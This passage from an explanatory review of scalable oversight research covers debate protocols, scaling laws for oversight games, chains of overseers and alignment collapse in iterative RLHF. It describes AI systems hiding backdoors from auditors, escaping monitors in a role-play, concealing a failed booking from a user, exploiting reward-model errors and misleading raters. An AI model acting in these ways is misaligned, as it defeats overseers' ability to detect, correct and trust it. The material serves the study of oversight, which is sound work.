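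Telling the judge to reject any argument with too many steps would stop this trick, but it would also stop honest people from making long arguments. The judge cannot distinguish an argument without errors from one with a single error that nobody can find.

The prover-estimator protocol changes what the opponent has to do:

1. The prover splits the claim into smaller ones, as before.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true.
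3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim, and both sides earn rewards according to how the estimates hold up.

The estimator now only needs to give probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth with the available computing power, a condition cryptographers call computational indistinguishability. It no longer needs to find the error. In the prime example, it could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong without finding the factor. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 claims are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion.

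This also shows a limitation of the protocol. If the number were prime, the estimator could give the same probabilities, and the honest prover couldn't refute them either. The guarantee therefore assumes that a true claim has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion still holds when every step becomes slightly less certain. There are better proofs that a number is prime than checking every range, but nobody knows how many of the questions that matter for AI oversight have stable arguments. The protocol also assumes that the judge answers the smallest questions reliably and that training produces debaters who play well. The guarantee is about ideal debaters and doesn't predict how a trained language model would argue.

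### How far can a weaker overseer reach?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured oversight in four games between language models, in which one side tried to oversee and the other tried to get past it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role, based on who beat whom, and used the model's Chatbot Arena rating as a measure of its general ability. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role grows with general ability.

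In Debate, a model judged a debate between two others without seeing the source text. Mafia is a party game in which five villagers try to identify a secret killer. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a malicious function in a program and another audited it. Wargames was a role-play in which an AI tried to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tried to stop it. The table gives the estimated success of oversight when the overseen system is 400 Elo points more capable than its overseer, a gap at which people would prefer its answers about 91% of the time.

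| Game | Success of oversight at a 400-point gap | As general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters' success stays flat |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Both sides improve, villagers faster |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Monitors improve, escapees stay mostly flat |

Debate looks best at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so this is barely any oversight. More encouragingly, the last column shows that more persuasive debaters didn't make judges worse, presumably because the debater with the right answer had become more persuasive too. Judges with more general ability did better on three of the four sets of questions and about the same on the fourth.

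The percentages are less reliable than they look because they come from the fitted lines. In the Backdoor Code matches, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest auditors, which is hard to reconcile with a 10% success rate for oversight unless the lines extend well beyond those matches. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a working backdoor but no better at hiding it. The attackers were following a prompt and had not been trained to deceive. Every judge was a language model, so the results are weak evidence of how well people would judge the same debates.

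Since one step rarely covers a large gap, developers might use a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the steps' success rates. Whether the chain helps depends on the overseer's edge, which is how far its rating in the game exceeds that of an opponent of equal general ability. The table applies their formula to a total gap of 400 points, with skill in both roles rising one point for each point of general ability.

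| Steps in the chain | No edge | 400-point edge | 800-point edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% | 94% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% | 93% |

A chain helps only if the overseer already has an edge, because otherwise extra steps just add chances to fail. Given an edge, a chain can help a lot when the total gap is larger. At a gap of 800 points and an edge of 800, the success rate rises from 50% with one step to 88% with five. Developers would therefore need to find tasks or rules that favour the overseer, as the prover-estimator protocol tries to do for debate.

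The multiplication assumes that steps fail independently, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may compound. A model that is secretly working against its developers has a reason to pass the next one as safe. Small failure rates also add up. If developers had to repeat the process every month, with a 1% chance of permanently losing control each time, their chance of still having control would fall to half in under six years.

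### Learning what people want during use

A chain of overseers still finishes its work before anyone uses the final system. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the agent should also keep learning about people's preferences afterwards. It can learn from feedback people give as they watch it act, from their answers when it asks about outcomes it is unsure of, and from evidence in its surroundings of what they want.

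With continual updating, nobody has to plan for situations that never arise, and it was planning for these that made the information requirement so large in the theorem by Marklund's team. But the feedback has to arrive before the harm does. Someone watching an agent loosen the safety limits on a power grid can object in time only if they notice and understand the change before a blackout. Having the agent ask questions helps only where it is unsure, so questions don't catch its confident mistakes. Marklund's team prove nothing about continual updating and leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

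The agent also gains some control over its own judge, because it chooses which actions to take while people are watching, which questions to ask and how to word them. In the simulations by Williams's team, the policy did well partly by hiding a failed booking from the user. An agent that keeps learning from users misled in this way would treat their satisfaction as evidence that it had understood them.

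### When the policy trains its own judge

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this influence mathematically by treating repeated RLHF as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then learns from feedback on its outputs. Standard training maximises the current reward model's score and ignores how the policy's outputs will affect later reward models. Gauthier's team argue that the policy can then keep exploiting the reward model's errors, and that retraining on those outputs can reinforce them, a failure they call alignment collapse. In their tests with small neural networks, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people want. Wolf's team, by contrast, found that retraining helped when they restarted the policy each time, so repeated feedback risks collapse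 but does not usually cause it.

A policy that took the reward model's next update into account would maximise something else:

effective reward = current score + effect of this answer on later scores.

If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, their formula for the second part comes to

(label − current score) × s,

where s measures how strongly learning from this answer shifts the scores of the policy's answers in general. An overrated answer gets a correct label that is lower than its score, so the second part is negative and the answer becomes less attractive. Suppose s is 0.5, and the policy can choose between a trick and an honest answer.

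| Answer | Current score | True worth | Effective reward, correct labels | Effective reward, if the trick fools raters into a label of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Honest | 3.5 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

Standard training favours the trick because 5 is more than 3.5. With correct labels, the longer view reverses the choice. Gauthier and colleagues therefore add an approximation of the missing part to the policy's training, and report that this prevented collapse in controlled simulations and with a small, 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

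The last column shows what happens when the labels are wrong. Their basic analysis assumes that feedback reveals an answer's true worth, but if the trick also fools the raters, the added part rewards the policy for teaching the next judge to overrate it. MONA would remove that incentive, because it gives an action no credit for its later results. Taking the judge's future into account therefore helps when raters can recognise a bad answer once they see it, but it gives the policy a reason to mislead them when it can.
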